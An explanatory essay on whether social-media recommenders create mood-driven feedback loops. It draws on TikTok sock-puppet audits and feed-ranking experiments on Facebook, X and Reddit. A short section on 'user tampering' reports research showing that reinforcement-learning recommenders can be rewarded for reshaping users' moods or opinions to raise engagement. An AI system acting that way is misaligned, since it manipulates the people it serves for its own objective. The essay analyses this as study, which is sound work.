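# Recommender feedback loops that work through the user's mood

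## The feedback loop and its parts

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, from a large stock of videos, posts or products, to show a particular person. On social media, it fills the feed. Most recommenders on the large platforms rank items by engagement. They predict how likely the person is to click on, watch or reply to each item, and put the items with the highest predictions at the top. The system then uses what the person does next to make later predictions. This is a feedback loop because the items the system shows affect the behavior it learns from.

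Part of the loop may run through the user's mood, since what people watch can affect how they feel, and how they feel can affect what they watch next. Reports of users whose feeds grew sadder as they did raise two questions. One is whether these spirals fit existing formal models of recommenders and their users. The other is what it would take to penalize a recommender for shifting its users' moods or other inner states.

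### What a recommender records

*Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the field's narrow meaning of engagement: any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions. A platform may care more about advertising revenue, or about whether people are happy enough to return, but nobody has a good way to trace those outcomes back to the choice of one video at one moment. Platforms use clicks and watch time as proxies because they can measure them immediately. According to the essay, YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time, counting an ignored video as zero and one abandoned after a minute as one minute. On TikTok, watching a video to the end is a strong signal.

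This kind of recorded behavior is an *engagement signal*, whether the recommender treats it as evidence of interest or as a reward to maximize. The recommender's *policy* is the rule that uses this signal to choose the next items.

The record of a user's reactions grows quickly. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half the videos and watching 20 seconds of each of the others on average, leaves reactions to more than half a million videos. To predict the reaction to a new video, the system in effect looks up how similar users reacted to similar videos. This works without any description of what the videos are about. One common technique represents users and videos as points in a space of several hundred dimensions, placing each user near the videos that suit their past behavior. Videos about grief can end up close together in that space even if nobody has labeled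 them as sad.

Engagement does not measure whether a user likes the content. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models engagement as agreement between content and opinion, but acknowledges that people also engage with things that offend or enrage them. Similarly, a user who watches a sad video for a long time may or may not like it.

### One user and four links

Take an invented user, Dana, who normally watches cooking clips and football. On Friday, at the end of a week in which she lost her job, a video comes up of a man reading a letter to his dead father. She watches all ninety seconds of it. On another day she would have swiped past after five. Four links could turn that moment into a loop:

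1. Dwelling changes the system's profile of her.
2. The profile changes the feed.
3. The feed changes her mood.
4. Her mood changes her dwelling.

Ninety seconds is far longer than the system had predicted, so the update moves Dana's profile toward those of people who finish videos about loss. The profile only estimates how she will respond and has no entry for the job.

With the new profile, predicted watch time rises for videos of funerals and breakups, and some of them now outrank the cooking clips. Platforms limit this effect by varying the posters and topics in the feed, partly because even the best predictions are poor, and by showing unfamiliar material to see whether the user responds. The profile therefore affects the feed less than it would if videos were ranked by predicted watch time alone, and how much less varies by platform.

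By Sunday Dana has watched two hours of sad videos. To judge whether they changed her mood, we have to compare how she feels with how she would have felt after a different feed, or after none. She had just lost her job, and she might have felt as bad after watching the cooking clips. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make this kind of comparison for preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, with random recommendations as one possible standard. The *induced shift* is the part of the change that is due to the recommender, and the *baseline* is the path against which we measure it.

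The loop closes if a lower mood makes Dana dwell longer on sad videos, perhaps because they match what she already feels. But *A Survey of Affective Recommender Systems* (Hasan and Bunescu, 2025) gives the example of people who choose an upbeat film to lift their mood. If Dana did that, her low mood would add cheerful videos to the record, and the loop would tend to correct itself.

Even when all four links push in the same direction, the *loop gain*, the share of a change that comes back after one full pass, determines whether the change levels off or keeps growing. Suppose Dana's mood drops by one point, and the effect on the profile and feed lowers it by another half point, a gain of 0.5. The next pass lowers it by a quarter point and the one after that by an eighth, so the total drop approaches two points. With a gain of 1.2, each pass lowers Dana's mood by more than the one before, and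 the fall continues until something limits it, such as Dana closing the app. The gain is roughly the product of the strengths of the links, so a single weak link can keep the whole loop stable.

The links also require different evidence. Researchers can study how dwelling affects the feed by running their own accounts and recording what the feed shows. They need human participants to study how the feed affects dwelling, because that effect occurs within a person like Dana.

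### Mood, taste and depression

Several different states could make someone finish a sad video. Hasan and Bunescu classify them using the psychologist Klaus Scherer's typology. Attitudes, which include preferences and likings, are stable evaluations of particular things or people. Emotions are short, intense responses to something specific. Moods, such as cheerfulness, gloom or irritability, are more diffuse and last longer, and they affect perception and behavior without being about anything in particular. Dana's taste for cooking clips is an attitude.

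Definitions of mood differ on how long it lasts. *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions*, a paper on how people respond to the sounds around them, gives a duration of hours or even days. *The Value of Extracting Clinician-Recorded Affect for Advancing Clinical Research on Depression*, which classifies the notes in health records, uses "mood" for experience over days and weeks and "affect" for shorter responses. A range of hours to weeks covers both definitions.

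Moods also tend to return to a usual level. The DynAffect model, which *Dynamics of affect modulation in neurodevelopmental disorders (DynAMoND)* takes as a starting point, describes each person by their usual mood, or "home base", how strongly their mood reacts to events, and how strongly it returns to the base. This return constantly counteracts the loop, so Dana's mood keeps falling only if the feed lowers her mood faster than it recovers.

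Even if Dana is back to her usual self by the following Thursday, her profile may still reflect the weekend until enough newer behavior outweighs it. A recommender that treats a passing mood as a lasting taste can keep showing her sad videos after she has stopped wanting them. She might swipe them away, which would correct the profile, or they might lower her mood again. Which of these happens depends on the two links in the loop that run through her.

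Clinical depression is a disorder that clinicians diagnose from a group of symptoms lasting at least two weeks, including low mood, loss of interest, disturbed sleep and trouble concentrating. Dana has a low mood after a bad week, and a feed that lowered it further for an evening would not, by that alone, make her clinically depressed. An experiment that measures mood after twenty minutes of scrolling cannot show how a year of scrolling affects the risk of depression.

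### Recommendation as a decision process

To work out what a recommender's training rewards, researchers describe its task as a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices with uncertain outcomes. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) sets out the five parts of this process for a media platform. The *state* is the information the choice depends on, such as counts of the user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. An *action* is the item, or batch of items, that the system recommends. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. For example, it gives the probability that Dana's next record will show she finished a funeral video, given her present record and the system's recommendation of that video. The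 *reward* is the number the system is trained to make large, usually some engagement signal. The *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and the action. Kasirzadeh and Evans use two students to explain why this is doubtful for a recommender. Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because friends of his were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so they are in the same state in the decision process, yet Alice is more likely to open the next article, which is about federal politics. Dana would likewise share a state with any film student who finishes the same sad videos because he admires the editing.

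The hidden part is the *user state*, which includes the user's tastes, beliefs and mood. The system never observes it directly. It differs from the state in the basic decision process, which contains only what the system has recorded.

*Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a good policy in such a process by trial and error. The system acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy toward actions that led to more reward, including reward that arrived later. The quantity to maximize is

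r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the present recommendation, r₂ the reward from the next one, and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 every term but the first vanishes. Training then counts only the immediate response to each recommendation, and the resulting policy is *myopic*. The closer γ comes to 1, the longer the horizon.

Suppose Dana would watch video A for 30 seconds and then the next video for another 30. She would watch video B for only 20 seconds, but it would leave her in a state in which she watches the next video for 45. A myopic policy picks A because it counts only the first video. With γ at 0.9, A is worth 30 + 27 = 57 and B is worth 20 + 40.5 = 60.5, so the better policy picks B. B is worth more whenever γ is above 2/3. The calculation doesn't include mood. It favors B because B increases her later watching, whatever the reason for that increase.

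Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that recommenders had traditionally been myopic, but that there was a growing trend toward training them for long-term engagement, typically with reinforcement learning.

### Three claims about the loop

Public discussion tends to treat the parts of this loop as one phenomenon. Rand and Hendrix (2025), in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms*, present the account of Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral candidate at Cornell who came to the subject through her own eating disorder. She recalls that Instagram constantly matched her with videos about food and exercise and left no room for anything else. No single video was objectionable. In her view, the harm comes from recommending them together, so moderators who remove bad videos one at a time would miss it. Rand adds that obsessive users send the system an unusually strong signal, the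 system returns more of the same, and the obsession deepens. A feed that fills up with diet videos reflects a change in the software's estimate of Firullo, but separate evidence is needed to show that her obsession deepened.

The more modest claim is that there is a *profile loop*, in which engagement changes the system's estimate of the user, the estimate changes the feed, and the feed produces more of the same engagement. The user need not change at all. Suppose Dana finishes one in five of the sad videos she is shown, whatever her mood. When 5 of every 100 videos in her feed are sad, she finishes one of them. When the profile has drifted and 40 are sad, she finishes eight. Her recorded consumption of sad videos has risen eightfold, although her response to any given video hasn't changed. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models the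 system's estimate of the user and the user's actual interest as separate quantities, and lets feedback change both, whereas the traditional literature lets it change only the estimate.

In the *mood loop*, Dana does change. The feed lowers her mood, her lower mood raises the share of sad videos she finishes from one in five to, say, one in three, and the extra watching alters the feed again. This can happen even under an entirely myopic policy, which ranks each video by how long she will watch it tonight and gives Friday's video no credit for Sunday's watching. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the general point that removing an incentive for a behavior does not prevent it, since it may still occur incidentally. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is any change in a learning system's input data, such as a change in its users,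 that the system's own outputs cause. The term covers accidental changes as well as changes that serve the system's objective.

*User tampering* is the claim that a policy raises its long-run reward by using recommendations to change the user's state. Video B is a small example. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for predicting clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Firullo doubts that the platforms set out to harm anyone, and she may well be right, but well-meaning engineers can still set up training that rewards tampering.

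Each claim can be true even if the next is false. An audit can find that a feed narrowed without showing that anyone's mood changed, and an experiment can show that a feed lowers mood without showing that this increased the policy's reward. Tampering does not have to work through mood, and the case that Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate concerns political opinions. It also does not have to make people miserable. If sad users close the app early and stay away, long-horizon training would favor a policy that cheers Dana up.

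## Audits with automated accounts that have no mood

Researchers outside TikTok cannot see the profile its software builds of a user, but they can control what their own accounts watch and can record what appears in the feed. In a *sock-puppet audit*, a program runs each account under a fixed viewing rule, such as watching every video about depression to the end and skipping everything else. If two groups of accounts differ only in their rule and end up with clearly different feeds, the difference in viewing caused the feeds to differ.

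Audits of this kind cover the first two links in Dana's case, from dwelling to the profile and from the profile to the feed. Auditors measure the two together, because they know what the account watched and what the system recommended but never see the profile in between. The audits don't cover the two links that run through the user, because an automated account has no mood. Amnesty International's *Driven into the darkness* (2023) opens with a 13-year-old's account that plays a clip about overdosing, replays it and moves on. The account "doesn't feel anything" because it is a program, so even a hundred sad videos won't change how it treats the next one.

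An automated account can still take part in a profile loop, which does not require the user to change. If the account's feed fills up with sad videos, the profile loop was enough to cause that without any change in mood.

### Thirty accounts in January 2026

In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) tested whether TikTok treats users who ask for help differently from users who express distress. They ran 30 new accounts from January 1 to 7, 2026, and recorded 8,727 videos. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". Every account watched 14 of the search results for 10 to 15 seconds each, then scrolled through 40 videos a day in the For You feed, TikTok's main stream of recommendations.

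Within each half, five accounts followed each of three viewing rules. Every video played for about seven seconds while a language model, GPT-4o-mini, used a screenshot and the video's text to classify whether it was about mental health. "Engaged" accounts then watched the mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest. "Avoidant" accounts did the reverse, and "passive" accounts watched everything for six to eight seconds. No account liked a video or followed anyone, so watch time was the only signal after the searches.

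| Viewing rule | First-day search | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Distress | 45% | 27% |
| Engaged | Help | 45% | 18% |
| Passive | Distress | 20% | 19% |
| Passive | Help | 16% | 13% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 13% | 12% |
| Avoidant | Help | 11% | 9% |

All six groups had similar feeds on the first day. The engaged accounts' share of mental-health videos then rose for several days and leveled off, while the other accounts' share dropped sharply on the second day and stayed low. The wording of the search made almost no difference to how much mental-health content the engaged accounts received, but it did affect the mix. Supportive videos outnumbered potentially harmful ones after a search for help, and the reverse was true after a search that expressed distress.

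Potentially harmful videos appeared in every group, but the label covers more than sadness. Its largest categories were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity" (cheerful messages that dismiss real distress), with suicide and self-harm somewhat behind. The harm figures are also inconsistent. Their source table gives a second set for the For You feed alone, in which the engaged accounts' harmful share is about 42%. Search results made up 14 of the roughly 294 videos each account saw, so excluding them could not raise 27% or 18% to 42%. Either the two sets use different labels or one of them is wrong, though both show the highest share for engaged accounts and the lowest for avoidant accounts.

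The mental-health figures depend on how well the language model recognized mental-health videos. To check this, Jamie and colleagues had one person label 100 videos and compared those labels with the model's using the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's flags that are correct with the share of relevant videos it finds. A perfect score is 100%. The model scored 77% for mental-health relevance, 65% for potential harm and 64% for supportive content. For mental-health relevance, it flagged every relevant video in the sample, but 37% of the videos it flagged were about something else.

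Jamie and colleagues argue that errors of this size should matter little when comparing groups, since the same classifier labeled all the videos. This is reasonable for the gap between engaged and avoidant accounts, but it gives less support to their other main finding, that avoidance reduces mental-health content without eliminating it. If the model wrongly flags 8 of every 100 irrelevant videos, a rate consistent with its scores, then a feed measured at 45% mental-health content would contain about 40%, and one measured at 12% would contain only about 4%. Much of what was counted as mental-health content in the avoidant accounts' feeds may have been mislabeled.

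The seven-second minimum also makes avoidance look less effective than it might be. On an ordinary day Dana swipes past a sad video after five seconds, while these accounts watched every one for at least seven. And because all 30 accounts began with a search, there is no comparison group for how much mental-health content a new account gets without one. Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search leaves a lasting footprint, which is plausible, but this design can't separate the search's effect from TikTok's ordinary mix of videos.

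### The Wall Street Journal and Amnesty International

The best-known sock puppet audit is a video investigation that the Wall Street Journal published in July 2021. According to Tubefilter (2021), it used 100 new accounts with programmed interests such as dance, astrology or pets. The accounts gave TikTok a location and a birthdate, and signaled their interests only by lingering on videos or rewatching them.

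One account, kentucky_96, lingered on videos about depression and anxiety. According to 9to5Mac's description of the Journal's video, TikTok first showed it videos about relationships and breakups, after about 80 videos and 15 minutes, and the account swiped past them. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes, depression and mental health had overtaken relationships. From then on, 93% of the videos in the feed were about sadness or depression. This striking result comes from one account out of a hundred, so it doesn't show what a typical account with the same interest would have received.

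Amnesty International's 2023 audit compared four groups of automated TikTok accounts. Amnesty and two technical partners set up 40 accounts registered to 13-year-olds, 20 in the United States and 20 in Kenya, and ran each for just under an hour a day for ten days. TikTok disabled nine of the Kenyan accounts before the ten days were over. Each account watched a video twice if its description contained a term from its group's list and skipped it otherwise. One group used 150 terms related to mental health, another used 480 general terms such as "comedy", and a third used both lists. The fourth, which Amnesty called the funneling group, began with the mental-health list and switched halfway through to 64 terms more closely tied to depression and self-harm.

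In the two US groups that responded only to mental-health terms, such content reached an average of between 40% and 55% of the feed around days five to eight, but individual accounts varied. Four of the five US accounts with the broad mental-health list had peaks above 60%, and the fifth stayed below 45%. Some reached their first peak after 500 to 600 videos and others only after 1,500 to 2,000.

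Amnesty measured its results mainly by the same hashtags that made an account watch a video twice, so reviewers also checked a sample of 540 videos by eye. They judged 17% of the sampled videos from the first day to be potentially harmful, and 44% of those from the tenth. The sample came from just four accounts, all in groups that responded only to mental-health terms.

The accounts in the funneling group switched to rewatching only videos that matched a narrower list, somewhat as a worsening mood might change a person's viewing. The share of mental-health content recommended to the US accounts then fell. Videos matching the narrower list made up less than 1% of recommendations for four of the five accounts, so the accounts had almost nothing to rewatch, and Amnesty suggests that TikTok relied on other signals instead, such as current trends. A profile loop needs a supply of matching videos,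 and it can weaken when a user becomes more selective.

### How quickly feeds change, and where they stop

Content that isn't sad also draws this response. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) deployed 42 bots in the summer of 2024, programmed to favor videos about gaming, food or both. The bots sent strong signals by liking each video whose description matched, rewatching it one to three times and following its creator. They left other videos after 5% to 10% of their length. Most bots ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos.

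On average, the feed began to shift after about 66 videos for the gaming bots, 93 for those with both interests and 140 for the food bots. Over the whole run, videos that matched the bots' interests made up 67% of the feed for the first two groups and 52% for the food bots. In the first five gaming runs that Baumann and colleagues list, food made up 2% to 4% of the feed, so an interest in food raised its share more than tenfold. Someone who lingered on cooking clips, as Dana used to, would also have seen her feed narrow quickly.

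Even where the feed narrowed most, about a third of the videos remained outside the bot's interests. The next video was about gaming 68% of the time after a gaming video and 67% of the time after an unrelated one. Once the feed had shifted, one more matching video hardly affected what came next, which looks more like a settled mix than a runaway process. Baumann and colleagues are cautious about this interpretation because their model assumed that the mix had stopped changing, and a week may be too short to tell. They also had no neutral bots for comparison, because TikTok removed them.

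A later audit, for Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), separated the system's response from the feedback loop. A researcher first ran accounts by hand in France, rewatching videos about sadness or mental health. Programs then copied portions of different lengths from one account's watch history onto new accounts, waited 30 minutes and collected 201 recommendations. They did not watch or skip any of the recommended videos, so the accounts' behavior during collection could not influence later recommendations.

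When sad videos that the researcher had rewatched made up 4.9% of the copied history, almost 13% of the recommendations were sad. When they made up 7.6%, 16% of the recommendations were sad. Videos about self-harm made up a smaller share of the recommendations than of the history, but their share of the recommendations also rose as the accounts watched more of them. These results come from 12 accounts, two for each portion of the history.

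The increase from 5% to 13% is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the researcher skipped most other subjects, which gave the few sad videos far more weight than 5% of an ordinary person's viewing would have. The history also included rewatched videos on other mental-health themes, which may have led to sad recommendations too. More than doubling the share does not mean the loop gain is above 1, because the gain also depends on how the user reacts to the new feed. The accounts had no such reaction, so fitting these numbers to an equation requires assuming one.

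### A sad feed without a sad user

In the audits of sad and mental-health content, automated accounts that lingered only on such videos received many more of them, although nobody's mood had changed. A feed can therefore become sad without a mood loop. If a teenager's feed went from 5% sad videos to 45% over a week, that alone is not evidence that her mood fell during the week, because an automated account following a fixed rule can get the same result.

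The audits cannot show whether mood plays a part when people use the app. If Dana were in a mood loop, her feed would change faster than that of an account that started with her viewing habits and kept them. If she looked for something cheerful when she felt low, her feed would change more slowly, or start to change back. The audits would give the same results in either case, because no account in them had a mood that could vary.

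Auditors could program an account to watch for longer after each sad video and learn how TikTok responds to that change in viewing, as they did by accident with the funneling group. But they would have decided for themselves how mood affects viewing, and the actual effect can only be measured in people.

### Whether people's feeds would change as much

TikTok told the Journal that the bots' behavior is not representative of real users, according to 9to5Mac. This is a serious objection even to the modest claim about profile loops. In the 2026 audit, an engaged account watched every video it recognized as about mental health for about 32 seconds and left every other one after seven. People are less consistent. A researcher who studied how people use TikTok said in an interview published by the University of Washington (2024) that users watch only about 55% of videos to the end. But that figure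 covers all subjects, and someone in Dana's position could be much more selective about grief than about football.

Amnesty's 2023 audit contains the best test of the objection. The accounts with both lists reacted to mental-health videos just as the broad mental-health group did, but they also rewatched videos on hundreds of ordinary subjects. Mental-health content stayed below 1% of the feed in the US accounts and between 0.4% and 1.4% in the Kenyan ones. An account's other viewing can therefore affect whether its feed narrows at all. According to Marketing Magazine's *How TikTok’s algorithm works*, the Journal responded to TikTok in its video by pointing out that feeds narrowed even for bots with diverse interests, but this is hard to compare with Amnesty's result without comparable figures. Dana on her bad weekend probably falls somewhere between the two groups, because she watches sad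 videos for two hours but has not lost interest in everything else.

Other comparisons suggest that the programs understate the drift. When Amnesty's researchers scrolled by hand in 2023, videos about mental-health struggles made up between 57% and 72% of the feed within about 20 minutes, compared with several hours for the automated accounts. A person can recognize a sad video by its music or images, while the programs relied on words in the description, and some of the most extreme videos had no description. Real users also like, save and search, which Amnesty's accounts avoided doing. The manual test shows that the programs missed many sad videos, but because the researchers were following a script, it doesn't show whether an ordinary viewer would focus on such videos so consistently.

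There is little direct evidence from real users' feeds. At the inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide, investigators found that about 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she had viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. The coroner concluded that social media had contributed to her death. Amnesty cites the 13% figure to show that a feed can be dangerous without being saturated with such posts. That share is well below the 40% to 55% found in the 2023 audit, but it comes from a different platform and is an average over six months. Amnesty also could not check how the investigators had categorized the posts.

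A student in Manila with bipolar disorder, whom Amnesty calls Luis, estimated that 80% of his feed concerned mental health when he felt low. He said the sad videos kept coming on days when he was happy, as we would expect if the recommender's profile of him changes more slowly than his mood. But he was estimating from memory, and we don't know what a scripted account with his viewing history would have received. Viewing data from distressed users can get closer to that comparison.

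On balance, the objection casts more doubt on the percentages than on the mechanism. Feeds responded to watch time in every audit, under different rules and in different years, so a user whose viewing narrows for a while should expect some of the same response. However, the 45% and 93% figures come from accounts that watched almost nothing but one kind of video.

### TikTok's account of its safeguards

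TikTok gave Amnesty a fuller reply in two letters in 2023. It said that its systems interrupt repetitive patterns so that videos that may be fine occasionally do not appear in clusters, and that these systems cover sadness, hopelessness and misery. Users can also refresh their feed or filter it by keyword. In the second letter, TikTok disputed the idea that viewing reveals identity, saying that some people enjoy baking videos without being bakers. Similarly, someone can watch sad videos without being sad, which is a reason to be careful about inferring a user's mood from their watch time.

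In March 2025 Amnesty asked TikTok what had changed since its first audit. According to Amnesty, TikTok listed well-being measures that were mostly in place already, and did not comment on the new findings before publication. Amnesty ran accounts by hand that summer, and within 15 to 20 minutes their feeds were almost exclusively mental-health videos, up to half of them sad or depressive. Amnesty saw no sign of anything breaking up these clusters of videos.

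The engaged accounts of January 2026 leveled off at 45%, compared with the Journal's 93% five years earlier. The lower figure doesn't show that TikTok improved, because the two audits used different viewing rules and counted different things. A ceiling by itself isn't evidence of a safeguard either. Baumann's gaming bots leveled off at 67%, and TikTok has no obvious reason to protect anyone from gaming videos. Ordinary variety in the feed, or a limited supply of matching videos, could also produce a ceiling.

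None of these audits ran two sets of accounts at the same time under the same viewing rule, one responding to sad videos and the other to a harmless subject that is about as common on the platform. That comparison would better test whether TikTok's system disperses sad videos in particular. If it does, sad videos should level off at a smaller share of the first set's feeds than videos on the harmless subject do in the second set's.

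## Experiments on whether the feed changes how users feel

Two links in the loop run through Dana, one from the feed to her mood and one from her mood to what she watches. Researchers test the first link with randomized experiments, in which they change the feed for some randomly chosen participants and leave it alone for the rest. Some people in both groups will lose a job or have a bad week, but in a large sample random assignment spreads these events about evenly. If the groups then differ in mood, the change to the feed probably caused the difference.

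Experiments have shown that posts affect how people feel while they read. It is less clear whether changing the feed alters people's mood over weeks. The closest test of whether mood affects what people look at next is a small experiment on web browsing.

### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some emotional posts from users' feeds without asking them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel tests on a total of 689,003 people. One test reduced the number of posts containing a positive word, and the other reduced the number containing a negative word. Each time a feed loaded, the software omitted each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. The posts stayed visible on friends' own pages. The control groups'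 feeds lost a similar share of posts at random, so that any difference would come from the emotional words and not from seeing fewer posts.

Kramer and colleagues measured the percentage of positive and negative words in users' posts that week, but did not ask users how they felt. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and negative words rose by 0.04. Among people who saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The average user wrote fewer than 200 words, so the largest change amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five or six users.

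The two largest effects here were both 0.02 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ from one another. In a ranking of 1,000 people, a change of that size would move the person in the middle by about eight places.

Even a large effect on word counts would be hard to interpret as a change in mood. The phrase "not happy" contains a positive word. Someone who feels low may write a cheerful post because friends will read it. They may also write nothing, and the analysis covered only people who posted during the week. People may also pick up their friends' topics and vocabulary without sharing their feelings, as when everyone complains about the same snowstorm. Kramer and colleagues reply that imitation can't explain why hiding negative posts led people to use more positive words. This is a fair argument, but it relies on the smallest effects in the experiment, 0.008 SD and 0.001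 SD.

Facebook treated users' acceptance of its Data Use Policy as informed consent to the experiment. The journal did not retract the paper, but its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

### Asking people while they scroll

Later experiments asked people directly how they felt. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X users' feeds before the posts appeared on screen (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). The 1,256 people who completed the ten-day study were Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and had at least some politics in their feeds. After three days with ordinary feeds, the extension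 spent a week moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed for one group, and adding more of these posts for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds did not change.

A short survey occasionally appeared between posts, asking users to rate emotions such as anger and sadness on a slider from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("extremely"). Compared with the control group, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points lower and their sadness 3.7 points lower, while people who saw more hostile posts rated their anger 5.1 points higher and their sadness 4.4 points higher. The slider labeled 25 as "a little", so the changes in anger were about a fifth of the distance from "none at all" to "a little". Ratings of calm and excitement did not change.

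A day after the experiment ended, participants also reported how often they had felt various emotions on social media during the previous week. The groups did not differ significantly, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived.

The placement of the survey supports that interpretation. In both experiments, it appeared where a hostile post had just been or would have been, so one group tended to answer right after a hostile post and the other did not. The first experiment moved down an average of 85 posts a day and the second added only 11, yet the effects on emotion were about equal. This suggests that people were mostly reporting their reaction to the last thing they had read. The survey measured an emotion, and the later questionnaire showed no sign that it had become a mood. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change detectably either. If feeling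 angrier or sadder changed how people used the site, the effect was too small for this experiment to find.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of Twitter's own engagement ranking. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US Twitter users: the ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

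The tweets picked by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), sadness (0.22 SD) and anxiety (0.23 SD) than the recent ones. Readers said these tweets made them feel angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. The ranking seems to have favored emotional tweets of every kind. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would leave people happier and less upset, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back.

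This experiment is good evidence that ranking by engagement can make a feed sadder than the user's choice of accounts alone would. It can't show how the ranking affects users' mood, because nobody used either version of the feed for long. Each participant read about twenty tweets with the two sets mixed together, so any mood that built up would have affected the ratings of both.

### Trials that lasted for months

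Some of the largest experiments on ranking were about politics. Around the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In related experiments, they limited reshared posts or showed people less from politically like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these studies as finding that none of the changes detectably affected polarization or other political attitudes. In 2026, Gauthier and colleagues reported that switching X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds did not change hostility toward the other party either. People's moods can change while their views of the other party stay the same, so these results are not evidence for or against a mood loop.

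Stray and colleagues ran a longer trial that did measure well-being. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives, which a browser extension applied. Two of the alternatives moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both parties. The last added news from reliable sources.

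Stray and colleagues measured well-being mainly with the WHO-5, a questionnaire on how often during the past two weeks people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. This is much closer to a measure of mood than a slider beneath a single post. They found no effect on WHO-5 scores. They also asked some participants each week whether reading the platform that day made them feel angry, sad or disgusted, and again found no effect, though relatively few people answered. An index of people's experiences on the platforms, such as meaningful connections and things that had affected them negatively, worsened slightly, by 0.038 SD.

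The trial was large enough to detect a change of 0.027 SD in polarization, so it would probably have detected a sizeable average effect on well-being too. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey. Most importantly, none of the five rankings was designed to make feeds more or less sad. The result counts against the idea that any substantial change in ranking will shift people's mood, but someone like Dana could still be sensitive to a feed full of posts about grief.

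### A filter that made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a July 2026 working paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, reports a larger effect in an unexpected direction. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of the 664 participants. It counted a post as toxic if software predicted that about a third or more of human raters would call it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Some of the comparison participants had nothing hidden, and others had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

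Participants filled in the GAD-7 and the PHQ-8, standard questionnaires on symptoms of anxiety and depression, before the experiment and after six weeks. Symptoms in the group whose feeds were filtered to remove insults rose by 0.15 SD relative to the comparison groups, or about 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and 1 point on a 27-point depression scale. They were still higher at a follow-up after twelve weeks. Hiding posts at random had no effect, so seeing fewer posts does not explain the result.

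Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the main reason is social. The filtered group became 0.34 SD lonelier, and symptoms rose more among people whose feeds contained more posts from peers. A rude post from a friend still shows what the friend cares about and is arguing over. People may also feel better about themselves when they see others behaving badly, and the filtered group did rate themselves less favorably compared with others.

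This is a surprising result from a fairly small sample, and it needs replication. In the larger trial by Stray and colleagues, one of the five rankings also pushed toxic posts down, and well-being across the five did not change. If the smaller study's result holds up, it is the clearest evidence here that changing the content of a feed for several weeks can change how people feel. It would also mean that we can't predict from the tone of the posts whether people will feel better or worse. Hiding videos about grief from Dana might spare her some sadness, or it might cut her off from people who have been through something similar. The experiment removed hostile posts rather than sad ones, so we can't tell from it which is more likely.

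Experiments in which people give up a platform altogether measure the effect of the whole platform rather than of its feed alone. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, Allcott and colleagues found in 2020 that leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved well-being by 0.09 SD. In a later study, leaving before the 2020 election improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by about 0.06 SD. But a person who leaves Facebook loses the ranking, the posts and the contact with friends all at once, and has more time for other things, so the improvement could come from any of these changes. The figures therefore don't isolate the effect of engagement ranking. They don't set an upper limit on it either, since different parts of the experience may push mood in opposite directions.

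### From mood to the choice of content

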